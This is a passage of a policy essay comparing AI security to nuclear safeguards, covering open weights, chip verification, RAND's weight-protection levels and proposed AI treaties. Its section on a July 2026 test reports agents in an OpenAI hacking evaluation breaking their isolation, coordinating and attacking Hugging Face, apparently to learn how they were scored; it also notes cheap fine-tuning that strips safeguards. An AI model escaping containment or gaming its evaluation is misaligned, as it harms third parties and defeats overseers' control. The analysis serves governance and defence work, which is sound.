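Some companies publish their model weights because they consider it good business. Nuclear security never had to deal with this, because no state gives plutonium to anyone who asks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025. Many are variations on others, and most don't matter for security, but nobody can take back the ones that do once they are published.

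The benefit of guarding closed weights depends on how far open models trail them. If an open model matches a closed one after six months, stealing the closed one gives the thief at most a six-month lead. The evidence suggests that open models trail by months. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which it claimed could rival the leading closed systems. In April 2026 Ansari cited an assessment that Chinese models, many of them open, become competitive within months of leading American releases. A company's claim to have matched a rival is weak evidence about the abilities that matter for security, so the gap may be wider for some of those abilities.

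DeepSeek built R1 despite American export controls, which supports the critics. But the company reported training the underlying model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips, so it still relied on the physical input.

A few months' delay could still be valuable, because software companies could use a closed model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had anything as capable. This aim is more modest than the nuclear one of keeping material away from terrorists permanently.

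Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, thinks restricting open models could make matters worse. Countries that can't afford large data centres would turn to unofficial channels or foreign providers, and nobody would supervise how they used the models. He also cites research showing that further training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, can undermine a model's safeguards, even in some closed models. But the owner of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut the customer off, which is impossible when somebody runs the model at home. His argument is stronger for small models than for the most capable ones, which few people in poorer countries have the chips to run.

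### Which checks work today

Ansari assessed twenty ways of using hardware to enforce rules on AI. His ratings give a fair idea of what a treaty could rely on:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection of data centres; cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring; export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Locating chips by signal delay; a register of chips; identity checks on large customers |
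| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations; proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches that a state cannot defeat |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments have approved them cryptographically |

The location check is the nearest to being ready. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

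d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km. An owner can add delay and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The cheat would be to extract the key and answer from a permitted site. Ansari quotes an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. An owner could also simply disconnect the chip, so the check needs a penalty for silence.

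Counting a chip's operations is harder. The H100 has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the owner's software can access them. Counters whose readings a hostile government could not falsify would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread through the world's data centres. If work started at the end of 2026, inspectors would have them between about 2032 and 2034.

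Proof of training is at a similarly early stage. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals, and a checker would later repeat a short stretch of training to see whether it led from one copy to the next. The checker would need the weights and the training data, which the developer wants to keep secret. One proposal is to repeat the training on computers that both sides trust, but nobody has yet developed a secure and efficient way to do this.

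How much inspectors would learn about a company's secrets depends on what they need to check. They can count chips and confirm their location while learning very little about the company's models. Finding out what the chips compute is far more intrusive, and the techniques that might limit the intrusion are the least mature. Belfield would restrict inspectors to randomly chosen racks, where they would look only for tampering with the monitoring equipment. That seems acceptable to a company, but the monitoring equipment mostly does not exist yet.

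The equipment would not have to be unbreakable. Ansari thinks a state with a good laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but that altering thousands would be too expensive. He compares the right standard to the IAEA's, that tampering should leave evidence inspectors can find. He worries more about a hidden flaw that a government introduces during design or manufacturing, since it would affect every chip.

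Putting an off-switch in every advanced chip would raise a political problem that nuclear inspections never did. Whoever held the keys could disable another country's data centres, whereas the IAEA cannot shut down a reactor from Vienna. Few governments would accept the United States or China holding those keys.

### Do the remaining differences matter?

Critics also say that governments don't agree about AI's dangers as they did about nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that the leading states agree remarkably well that advanced AI could threaten their security, and that testing models will supply evidence where scientists still disagree. But the United States and China did not join Finland's joint statement, which suggests that governments can share a worry without wanting the same institution. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when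 each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a similar treaty is likely for AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

Belfield answers the charge that the IAEA itself has failed by saying that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and catching violations. The case of Iran supports the second point, since inspectors did report the breach, but it also shows that a report may have few consequences.

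AI Frontiers adds that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so strict controls on AI would cost far more. Belfield would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, which make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. That keeps the cost low but does not cover smaller systems, which are becoming more capable.

The article's last objection is that an AI treaty would have no natural threshold to enforce, because the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. This is true, but it matters less for security than for non-proliferation. The physical protection convention already sets rather arbitrary thresholds between its categories of nuclear material, and guards can work with them.

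### Chips, weights and know-how

Know-how is the part of AI that fits the nuclear model worst. It consists of training methods, techniques for saving memory and the experience of people who have built large models, and it spreads whenever an engineer changes jobs. Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, describes how nuclear secrets also leaked when Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate, even under protection as strict as at Los Alamos.

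Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs the plutonium, so leaks of know-how did not ruin nuclear security. In AI, better know-how reduces the number of chips a developer needs, so leaked ideas weaken hardware controls.

| | Scarce physical input? | Can governments locate and count it? | Does guarding it limit who builds or uses AI? | Can outsiders check without learning secrets? |
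|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, while few companies can make them | Large sites, yes; scattered chips, poorly | It limits who builds the newest models, and use much less | Yes for number and location; not yet for what they compute |
| Closed weights | No | No, because copies leave no gap | Yes, until a leak or an equally good open model | Partly: they can examine the security around the file |
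| Published weights | No | No | No | Nothing left to protect |
| Know-how | No | No | Only briefly | Hardly |

Chips are the closest match to nuclear material, and a system for counting them could borrow a good deal from nuclear safeguards. Closed model weights don't meet the tests for counting, but their owners have strong commercial reasons to guard them. A duty to protect weights could therefore follow the model of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, setting standards for how weights are guarded without requiring an inventory of them.

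## What a physical protection treaty for AI would contain

Under the amended physical protection convention, a state has to guard certain items, appoint a regulator, prosecute thieves and warn its neighbours. Most of these duties have an AI counterpart, and three documents supply much of the detail. RAND (2024), an American research institute, set out how to protect model weights against increasingly capable attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft rules for the strictest of RAND's five security levels. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a regulator of American AI companies, informed by a study of seven security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemical sites.

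None of these documents is a draft treaty. In the table, "illustration" marks an invented step.

| Nuclear duty | AI counterpart | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Covered items | Unreleased weights and the sites that hold them | RAND for weights; Thiergart and colleagues for sites |
| Categories | Classes based on what a thief could do with the model | Illustration; Mitch and colleagues use training compute |
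| Minimum protection | A RAND level for each category | Levels from RAND; matching them to categories is an illustration |
| Assurances before export | Assurances before weights go to a data centre abroad | Illustration |
| National authority | A regulator with power to inspect and penalise | Mitch and colleagues |
| Duties on operators | Security plans, audits and test attacks | Mitch and colleagues |
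| Notice of theft | A report to the regulator within 72 hours, then a warning to other states | Report from Mitch and colleagues; warning is an illustration |
| Offences and extradition | Stealing weights, or knowingly running stolen ones | Illustration |
| Contact points and review | A named office in each state; frequent conferences | Illustration |

### What the treaty would cover

RAND concentrates on weights because they contain the result of everything a developer has spent on chips, data and research. A thief who had the weights would need only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its parts, and chips to run the model. The size of the weights file helps defenders, since copying terabytes takes time and may attract attention. The architecture is much smaller, and an engineer can memorize it.

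Thiergart and colleagues would also protect research methods, software, the data that go into a model (which an enemy could poison) and the model's outputs (which a rival could use to imitate it). Protecting all of this is sensible for a company, but a treaty that required it would be too broad. A state that promised to keep know-how secret might have to restrict where engineers could work, and other governments could hardly tell whether it had kept the promise.

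An AI treaty that copied the nuclear exclusion for military material would cover some copies of a model and exclude identical ones. Plutonium is in either a civilian store or a military one, but a company can supply the same model to hospitals and to a defence ministry. A thief would go for whichever copy was easier to steal. Governments would probably insist on the exclusion anyway.

The convention's oldest rule, on shipments abroad, is easier to apply to AI. A party could bar developers from placing model weights in a foreign data centre until the host government had promised a specified level of protection. This would give the treaty some influence over states that stayed outside it but wanted to host the newest models. Unlike the assurance for a plutonium shipment, which covers only transport, the promise would have to last as long as the weights stayed there.

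### RAND's levels as a design basis threat

A nuclear operator designs a site to defeat a particular set of attackers. RAND does something similar for weights with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
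| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; joint approval of sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that shield weights during use; four independent layers |
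| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it was meant to stop. Eight methods were probably feasible only for state hackers, so a company that ignored states could go without defenses against those eight.

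A nuclear design basis threat is usually a national secret, but RAND's security levels are public and general enough for a treaty to cite. RAND warns, however, that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

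The limit on outgoing data is the closest AI equivalent of a vault door, because it gives defenders time to respond to an alarm. The time a thief needs is

t = S / R

where S is the size of the file and R is the permitted rate. The 400-gigabyte model in the earlier example could leave in minutes over a fast connection, but at 1 megabyte per second it would take 4.6 days. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 28 hours.

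The experts disagreed about this measure too. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Part of the disagreement may come from what the model is used for. Suppose a million people use it at once, each receiving ten words a second. At about six bytes a word, the service must send 60 megabytes per second, and a thief with access to that capacity could copy out the whole file in under two hours. A model used only by a research team could have a much stricter limit.

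### Where the leading developers stand

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. The speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. By 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, put them at roughly SL3. None of these observers' estimates rests on a published audit.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stricter protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4. (Anthropic's levels do not match RAND's exactly.) The policy behind that step aims to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state hacking, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The policy does not aim to stop a state that designs a new attack specifically for Anthropic. Anthropic expects to need protection against states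 later, especially if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A misconfigured system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model early, and staff accidentally published the source code of a programming tool. In April, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Using a model without permission is different from taking its weights, but a company that makes basic errors has probably made others it has not found. The post also credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including a limit on outgoing data, although the network enforces this limit and SL4 calls for hardware enforcement.

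In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Thiergart and colleagues want it to be possible by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft would keep weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Staff would carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives. These restrictions might rule out training one model across several data centres.

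The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement. If it can't, that is a good argument for placing the duty on states, as the nuclear convention does.

### What law and company policy already require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice must say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and must report a theft of weights within five days. The security duty does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

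California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard for that security. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a definition without that condition, which is better because a report made after a death or injury comes too late to prevent it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

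Company policies are often more specific about attackers. By August 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind's policy recommends protection between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's policy calls for extra safeguards during development once a model reaches, or is likely to reach, its "Critical" threshold. But a company can change its policy without anyone else's agreement. The policy that Anthropic (2023) introduced had gone through seven versions by April 2026.

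Negotiators can start from these rules. A treaty would add a common minimum standard and a duty to other countries, neither of which a state law or company policy creates.

### The regulator and the operators

Mitch and colleagues propose a regulator inside the US Department of Commerce. Congress would have to authorise it. The department also promotes American business, so the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the nuclear principle that a regulator should be independent of bodies promoting the technology.

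The regulator would sort developers by how much computation they used to train their models. Those above 10^26 FLOP would submit a security plan, report quarterly and accept audits, site visits and test attacks by government hackers. Those between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP would meet basic standards and undergo a yearly audit. Those below 10^23 FLOP would register their models and certify themselves.

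Self-certification has a poor record. When American health officials began auditing hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves, they found widespread violations. In 2019, auditors found that some defence contractors lacked even multifactor authentication. An AI treaty could work without foreign inspectors, but it should require each state to inspect its own developers, just as the amended nuclear convention requires each state to inspect its own nuclear facilities.

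The American experience is also a reason to have a treaty. The legal authority for the chemical security programme expired in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce the programme's rules. If a treaty had required such a programme, the lapse would have been a breach, and other governments could have complained.

### Theft, prosecution and review

A warning that weights had been stolen would be useful even though other states could not recover them as they might recover plutonium. Software companies could quickly fix the flaws that the stolen model might exploit, and cloud companies could look for customers running it. The victim's government might hesitate to send the warning, because rivals would also learn that a copy was in circulation.

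The treaty's list of crimes would include stealing model weights, tampering with them, threatening to publish them and knowingly running a stolen copy. Many countries already prosecute hacking, and the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention provides for extradition, so the main addition would be the crime of running a stolen model. As with plutonium theft, a country that refused to extradite a suspect would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors. This could work against criminals and dishonest employees but would do little about state hackers, whose own government is unlikely to extradite or prosecute them.

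Contact points need almost no change from the nuclear version, but reviews must be more frequent, because an interval of five years or more is too slow for AI. American officials went more than a decade without updating the cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites, and some operators found it no longer relevant. An AI treaty could put its technical levels in an annex and let a yearly conference revise them without a new round of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar simplified procedure for technical changes.

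### Three items to classify

Suppose the treaty uses these invented categories:

| Category | What a thief would gain | Minimum protection |
|---|---|---|
| I | The ability to cause mass harm, beyond what any published model offers | SL4 |
| II | A clear advantage in serious crime over users of published models | SL3 |
| III | Mainly commercial value | SL2 |
| Outside | Nothing beyond a model that anyone can download | None |

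The first item is a new closed model, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. If tests suggest that a thief could use it to disable hospitals or power grids, it belongs in Category I and needs SL4. If the leading developers are at roughly SL3, their governments would breach the treaty the day it entered into force. Negotiators could soften the duty to what is "reasonable and practicable", as the nuclear convention does, but then any state could call SL4 impracticable.

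The classification also depends on tests, which are less reliable than weighing plutonium. The developer might test badly, or a thief might later find a better way to use the model. One training run can also produce several versions of a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes internal versions without safeguards and others that developers have deliberately trained to misbehave for research. These are the same size as the public version and took almost the same computing to produce, but they may be more dangerous, and some may never be evaluated. The treaty would therefore have to classify each version separately, and could not rely on compute alone to distinguish them.

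The second item is a large data centre. Destroying one could be very expensive but would release nothing comparable to radiation, so the building's category has to depend on the weights stored there. Weights can arrive over a network in minutes, so a site could move from Category III to Category I just as quickly, and a cloud company may not know what its customers have stored. The practical answer is to license certain sites for Category I weights and forbid developers to keep them anywhere else. The chips need their own rules because a thief who takes them gains computing power but no model.

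The third is an older model, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, whose developer published its weights two years ago. Mitch and colleagues' thresholds would put it in the middle tier, with yearly audits. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public. The invented categories place it outside the treaty regardless of how much harm it can do.

Under that rule, publishing a model's weights would end the duty to protect them. A developer that found Category I protection too expensive could avoid it by publishing the weights, which would also lower the category of every rival model of similar ability. An operator could not escape its duties under the nuclear convention by giving its plutonium away. The treaty could require a government's approval before anyone published a Category I model, but many states that would accept a duty to prevent theft would reject a rule on what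 owners do with their own models.

### A test from July 2026

Unlike nuclear material, AI agents can try to get out of the place where they are kept. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation with about 1,200 agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. They were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

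A treaty modelled on the nuclear convention would have handled this incident badly. The duty to report a theft would not have applied, because the agents attacked another company's computers and nobody stole OpenAI's weights. The criminal articles require intent, but prosecutors can't charge a program, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff wanted the attack. They might have been negligent, but the nuclear convention does not make negligence a crime. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so a duty to warn other states might not have arisen, although people all over the world use Hugging Face.

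A wider duty to report would have helped only a little. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company established on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. A 72-hour deadline starting from that discovery would have fallen on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline, because OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened than Hugging Face took to notice it.

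In nuclear security, the closest parallel to an AI agent is the insider, because both already have access. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct form of insider threat in their draft, written before the incident, but they include no measures designed for it. They expect defences against states to cover much of the problem. They are partly right, because a network with no outside connection should have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. But OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, so frequent checks that the barriers worked would have been more useful than a rule on paper, as at Y-12.

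A treaty could adapt by requiring states to guard against the model as well as protect it. Each state's threat assessment would include the model itself, and developers would have to report any action a model took outside its permitted limits, even if no one was hurt. Vetting guards has no good equivalent for models, because it relies on checking a person's past and watching them for years, and a developer may be testing a model that is only a few weeks old.

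### Protection without a slowdown

Governments could accept such a treaty without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or how fast it should advance, which is its main attraction. A state that wants to win the race has good reason to guard its weights, and so does one that wants everyone to stop. Neither would have to show the other its models. Some countries could also join with little effort. China is one of them, because most of its known leading models have published weights, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*. American companies would do most of the work. That might make China more willing to agree, but it might also make the treaty harder to ratify in Washington.

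The shared interest has a limit, though. Nuclear security is directed mostly at terrorists and thieves, whom every government wants to stop. From SL4 upwards, the attackers are governments, including those that would have to sign the treaty. RAND cites reports that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. A state may want both to protect its own weights and to steal everyone else's. It could promise not to steal them, but other states would find it hard to check whether it kept the promise.

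This suggests making SL3 the binding minimum even for Category I, with SL4 as a goal. States have a common interest in keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, the attackers SL3 addresses. The leading American companies would have to change little if the estimates of their security are right. The benefit would come from better security at newer developers and at foreign data centres that host their models, and from inspections to check those estimates.

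Strict security could also concentrate power. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to as few as a few dozen people. If a company or ministry kept a far stronger model than anyone outside knew about, a small group could use it against competitors or citizens with little risk of exposure. Companies already withhold security details. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), for example, has redactions, partly to avoid helping attackers, though all full-time employees can read the complete version.

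Developers can guard a model file without hiding what the model can do. A treaty could therefore keep security plans confidential while requiring developers to disclose test results. It could also protect employees who report abuses, as Mitch and colleagues propose. These safeguards would be worth including, but they would be much weaker if the government enforcing them were the one misusing the model.

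The other objection is that protecting weights does not constrain their lawful owner. A developer could meet every requirement of SL5 and still release a dangerous model, sell it to a repressive government or lose control of it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A protection treaty could not have required that pause. The nuclear convention does not stop a government from making weapons with its own plutonium either, but it operates alongside the NPT.

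It is hard to say whether better security would increase or reduce the remaining danger. Thiergart and colleagues name a company close to fully automating its AI research as a primary user of SL5, and such automation is what many critics most want to slow. The company might move faster once it no longer feared theft. But poor security also makes it harder to slow down, because a developer that pauses while its weights are easy to steal may lose its lead to whoever steals them. Making it easier to slow down seems more important than the risk of speeding up research if governments ever intend to agree on limits, but less important if they don't.

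## Proposed AI treaties: who would keep, inspect and enforce them

Most published proposals for an AI treaty go beyond protecting model weights and limit what the weights' owner may do, so they also need inspectors and some means of enforcement. They differ on who should inspect and enforce, and contain much less about who would receive the ratifications.

### A ban on large training runs

One of the most detailed texts is If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has fifteen articles. It comes from the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental work, would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. The drafters admit that they do not know international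 law well, and they call their numbers guesses:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report it in advance, with the code; the new agency may monitor or pause it |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at a declared site, within 120 days of entry into force |

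These limits are low by current standards. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a closely related text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It puts the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but a developer could not repeat that training run.

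Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are the most that an owner could keep together without declaring them. The draft rates each chip at 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 40% of that rate, reaching the banned level would take

t = 10^24 / (16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years. The same chips would pass the reporting threshold in 18 days and the limit on further training of an existing model in six months, so the draft is much better protected against secret new models than against secret changes to old ones. Someone could also buy a hundred such clusters for about $50 million and link them. If the links caused no delay, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. The draft counts linked clusters as one, which makes this illegal but doesn't help inspectors find it.

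Better methods would weaken the limit further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21, and the sixteen chips could produce it in about a week.

Both texts therefore restrict research as well as computing. Under the website's draft, parties would have to stop people from publishing or teaching banned research, such as more efficient training methods, and the agency might track the whereabouts of researchers who used to work on it. If the estimate is roughly right, the compute limit would not stay effective for long without restrictions on research, but many people who would accept a limit on data centres would reject them.

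### Inspectors, a council and the use of force

The website's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a staff, a yearly conference of all parties and a council of fifteen. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, but no veto. Inspectors would check chips continuously at declared sites, and owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until the agency had certified their destruction.

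Owners would keep their own chips, whereas the Baruch Plan would have put uranium in an international agency's custody. The agency would become a custodian of models, however, because it could demand copies during and after any training run that a party had to report. Over time it would collect other countries' models in one place, which would be an obvious target for spies. The draft includes only a promise of "robust security practices" to protect them.

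If the agency suspected a secret site, a majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let the team in within 24 hours. This is a weaker right than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The host would also have to approve the team's members.

Scher and colleagues changed the council so that it begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. They chose この two because they have the most capable AI, and the arrangement might persuade the two governments to join, since they would never let thirteen others outvote them. But a challenge inspection also needs both to agree, so either country could block an inspection of a site on its own territory.

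The proposed remedy is to let each of the two powers run its own verification with its intelligence services, and to require the technical staff to give both powers everything they learn. The two powers might find this enough, but countries such as Brazil or Kenya would have no such right to the raw information and would have to rely on what the two rivals told them.

Enforcement would start with sanctions and could escalate to what both texts call "Protective Actions". These would allow any party with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence to sabotage the project with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre, even in a country that had never joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider force even without a treaty rule, and that an explicit rule deters better and can limit abuse.

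The legal basis for enforcing a treaty by bombing is weak. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and it overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A group of states can't sign away the rights of a country outside the group. The parties could promise not to retaliate against one another, but a non-party would have made no such promise. Bombing also has a practical drawback, as inspectors found in Iran.

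### Chips as a reward, and audits at home

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote AI as well as supervise it. It would write common standards based on the work of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The agency would begin with remote checks and only later send inspectors to data centres. He notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree its model for comprehensive inspections.

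The agency would enforce its standards through a Secure Chips Agreement. Only states that met them could import large numbers of advanced chips. Only five chip-producing governments would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the agency to start without China, partly because China objects to American export controls and partly because the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage.

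He concedes that importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent a club that decides who may buy chips, as many states resent the NPT's division between nuclear powers and the rest. He replies that export controls already exist, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to join. This is a fair answer for Saudi Arabia but less persuasive for China, which would have to submit to an agency its rivals had designed.

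A treaty could also leave the checking to national bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty in which training above a compute threshold could continue only under close oversight. A network of AI safety institutes would audit each developer's models, information security and management, and could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. This plan resembles the physical protection convention more than the others do, because national bodies would carry out the checks.

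It has a similar weakness. Many of the most sensitive tests need secret access, so an institute may be able to run them only on developers in its own country, and other governments would then have to accept the result. An institute might hesitate to stop its own country's leading company. The tests are also poor evidence, and the British institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe.

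Two treaties with the same threshold and the same auditors could have opposite effects, depending on who bears the burden of proof. While the science is immature, development will normally continue if an auditor must show that a model is dangerous, and normally stop if the developer must show that it is safe. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil prefer to put the burden on the developer.

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation between 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) and 10^25 FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold range. Some plans also add a custodian. Tolga Bilge's, for example, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

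| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who inspects | Who holds chips and models | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | New agency and its council of 15 | The agency | Owners; the agency may demand copies of models | The council, then individual states, by force if necessary |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical staff, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Technical staff; the two powers separately | Owners, at monitored sites | The two powers, then individual states, by force if necessary |
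| Belfield | New agency | The agency, remotely at first | Owners | Chip-exporting states |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Treaty threshold, with audits above it | National institutes | Developers | The institutes, by pausing work |

### Would inspection be enough?

The lawyers Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part argument for American and Chinese restraint in November 2026. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) contends that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) adds that constraints on developing and releasing advanced AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She thinks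 it could work without trust if each side were confident enough that the other was also constrained.

How confident is enough depends on what each side thinks it could gain by cheating. Suppose the United States values the possible outcomes as follows, on an invented scale:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that China holds back, American restraint pays when

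4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means p must be at least two thirds. Good inspection could raise p that far. Now change the 3 to a 5, because American leaders have decided that winning the race alone would be the best result of all. Racing then pays more whatever China does, and better inspection alone cannot change that. The treaty would need a penalty large enough to cancel the gain.

Whether an AI treaty needs enforcers as well as inspectors depends partly on what leaders believe about AI. If they think uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for its owner too, inspectors may be enough. People at MIRI hold that view but still want bombing as a last resort, presumably because they do not expect every government to share it.

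### Who would receive the ratifications

The closing articles of the two MIRI texts cover revision, withdrawal and duration, but do not name a depositary or set a condition for entry into force. Belfield describes institutions and stages rather than treaty clauses, so he does not address either point.

The omission matters because rules in the website's draft depend on the date of entry into force. Governments have 120 days from that date to move their chips to declared sites. The date also determines which models count as existing ones, and therefore which fall under the stricter limit on further training. Without a rule for setting the date and somebody to announce it, a company could not tell which limit applied to its models.

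The draft sends proposals for amendment and notices of withdrawal to the new agency, so the agency may have been the intended depositary. But it would not exist until the treaty was in force, and a depositary has to collect ratifications before then. That is why the United States government is the depositary of the IAEA's Statute. Making the new agency the permanent depositary would also be awkward when a state withdrew, because the official who received the notice would have to certify that the state could no longer build dangerous AI.

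Washington and Beijing could act as joint depositaries, as three nuclear powers do for the NPT, so that neither would have to deposit its ratification solely with the other. But two registers can differ, as the case of North Korea showed, and a dispute would almost certainly arise over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspection through an agreement with the agency and the United States. This would keep Taiwan's chip factories under inspection without requiring any depositary to decide whether Taiwan is a state.

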